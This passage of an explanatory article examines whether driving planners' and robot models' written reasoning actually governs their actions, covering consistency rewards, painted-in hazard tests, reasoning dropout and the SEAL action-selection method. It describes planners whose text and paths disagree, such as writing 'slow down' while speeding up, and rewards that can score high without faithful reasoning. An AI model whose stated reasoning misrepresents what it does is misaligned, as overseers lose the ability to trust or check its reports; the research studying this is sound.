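Here $p$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the path's points. If $p$ is 0.6 with the original text and averages 0.5 with the replacements, the reward is $\tanh(1)\approx0.76$. If the path doesn't depend on the text, the two values are equal and the reward is zero, so rewriting the text to fit a path that the model computed separately would earn no reward.

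The reward has the opposite weakness to a reward for agreement, because it can be high even when the text affects the path in the wrong way. The imaginary planner that turns right after writing "left" would score highly, since replacing "left" with "right" would make the path it took less probable. Unusual replacement text could also lower the probability for reasons unrelated to its meaning, and the formula doesn't correct for this by subtracting the effect of a paraphrase.

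On the German roads, the planner trained with ADE-Swap had an average error of 4.20 metres and an overall consistency of 43.9%, almost the same as with the accuracy reward. Foutter and colleagues measured whether the text and path matched, whereas ADE-Swap rewarded how much the path depended on the text, so these results don't show that it failed to increase that dependence.

Another reward, ADE-Reason, was higher when the reasoning made the planner's own path more probable than it was without reasoning. Overall consistency fell to 25.0% with this reward, and the path error was 5.55 metres. Reasoning text can make a path more probable without describing it accurately.

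Researchers could run the missing experiment by training one planner for accuracy, one for consistency and one for reliance, then giving all three the same replacement texts and paraphrases. If the consistency reward raised agreement without making actions depend more on the reasoning, the planner trained with it would respond no more to new decisions in the replacement texts than the accuracy-trained one. The signed change in the path would also show whether the swap reward had taught the planner to respond in the right direction.

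### Painted-in hazards

Foutter and colleagues tested their planner in scenes where following familiar patterns should fail. They used an image generator to add hazards, such as a fire, a fallen cyclist or a car driving on the wrong side of the road, to 66 German scenes. Gemini then compared each model's text and path with its output for the original scene. The table shows how often each response received full marks.

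| Model | Text | Path | Text and path together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio and path accuracy | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Similarity to recorded output | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Path accuracy | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The researchers describe the last column as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo 1.5, but the difference is five scenes against three, which could easily be chance. The difference in path responses is larger, at 21 scenes against 10. However, Alpamayo differs from the Pinocchio planner in much more than its reward. The planner trained only for accuracy started from the same model as the Pinocchio planner, which responded well in just five more scenes.

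The separate scores also give some evidence that the path can respond to a hazard without relying on the text. The Pinocchio planner's path received full marks in 21 of the 66 scenes and its text in only 12, so in at least nine scenes the path reacted properly although the text was missing, vague or partly wrong about the hazard. If the two scores were unrelated, both would be full in about $12\times21/66\approx4$ scenes. Text and path together received full marks in five, although Gemini graded the combination separately.

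In one example of the opposite problem, the researchers added a cyclist, and the accuracy-trained planner wrote that it should slow down but planned a path that sped up. The Pinocchio planner wrote that it should brake and planned a path that did. Foutter and colleagues treat the results only as a rough indication of robustness, because the artificial images were unlike anything the models had trained on and even the best model failed most of the time.

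### When reasoning helps only during training

Training with reasoning can improve a model's actions even if the finished model writes no reasoning. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) tried to find out why, using robot models that normally describe the objects, the plan and the next movement before acting.

In "reasoning dropout", a model learns to write reasoning before its actions, but some training examples leave the reasoning out. After training, the model can act with or without writing reasoning. On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, it succeeded in 89.4% of attempts without writing reasoning. A model that always wrote its reasoning succeeded in 90.8%, so almost all of that performance was possible without the text.

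The other methods help explain the benefit:

- **Reasoning first, actions later:** training on reasoning alone before training on actions improved success by 5.4 percentage points over a model that never learned to reason.
- **Both at once, but separately:** training on reasoning and actions in separate examples improved it by only 1.9 points.
- **Reading without writing:** giving the model reasoning text during training, but not teaching it to write any, improved it by 2.9 points.
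- **Empty tokens:** adding meaningless tokens to give the model more computation lowered success by 3.8 points on average.

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to produce meaningful reasoning improves the model's internal representations of the scene. Extra computation doesn't explain the benefit, at least for their small model. This supports the earlier finding that DeepThinkVLA kept most of its gains when testers masked its reasoning text.

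Chen and colleagues suspect that training on reasoning and actions at once gave a weak result because the model learned to predict the two with largely separate parameters. Such a model could describe the scene well and act well, so its reasoning and actions could agree even though they shared little except the image. Chen and colleagues didn't examine the parameters directly, so this remains a guess.

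On more varied tasks with a real robot arm, the dropout model still picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle less often when it wrote out its reasoning. Chen and colleagues suggest that the simulated tasks were narrow enough for the model to memorise the relevant reasoning. A model may therefore benefit from the text during use as well as from training, and the two effects need separate tests.

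### Choosing actions that match the text

Developers can also enforce agreement while a robot is running. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do What You Say* with a robot model that writes a plan, such as "pick up the soup", and then acts. On familiar tasks, the model trained on the smallest dataset always wrote correct plans, and most failures came from the movements. For example, the robot might pick up the cream cheese instead of the soup.

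Their system, SEAL, generates ten possible action sequences for each plan and simulates the result of each one. GPT-4o compares the predicted final image with the plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes. No retraining is necessary. If each sequence has an independent 20% chance of matching the plan, and the checker is always right, the chance that at least one of ten will match is

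$$1-0.8^{10}\approx89\%.$$

SEAL succeeded in 94 to 97% of familiar tasks. On new combinations of familiar skills, using ten candidate sequences instead of one raised success by up to 15 percentage points. After the researchers changed the camera angle and background, SEAL succeeded only 45% of the time, but still beat the next best method by more than 17 percentage points.

This kind of agreement is useful even if the plan had no effect on the ten sequences the model generated, because the selection step connects the plan to the action. If a tester replaced "pick up the soup" with "pick up the butter" and one of the sequences picked up the butter, the checker should choose that one, so the whole system's action would depend on the text.

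The method depends on predicting accurately what each sequence will do. Wu and colleagues used copies of the simulator for this, which a robot in a real kitchen doesn't have. The checker can be wrong about fine contact between the gripper and an object, and it can't help if none of the ten sequences works. It also enforces the plan even when the plan is wrong.

In driving, when sound reasoning text calls for a safe manoeuvre and the model's path does something else, there is good reason to check the path, even if no one has established what caused it. Yu and colleagues judged the safety of Alpamayo 1.5's paths in the 100 cases where its text was sound. Of the 26 paths that didn't match the text, 7 were unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 that matched (3%).

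An alarm based on these human judgements would have flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths, but 19 of its 26 alarms would have been false. It would also miss unsafe paths that agree with mistaken text, such as when the text wrongly describes the road as clear and the car drives on.
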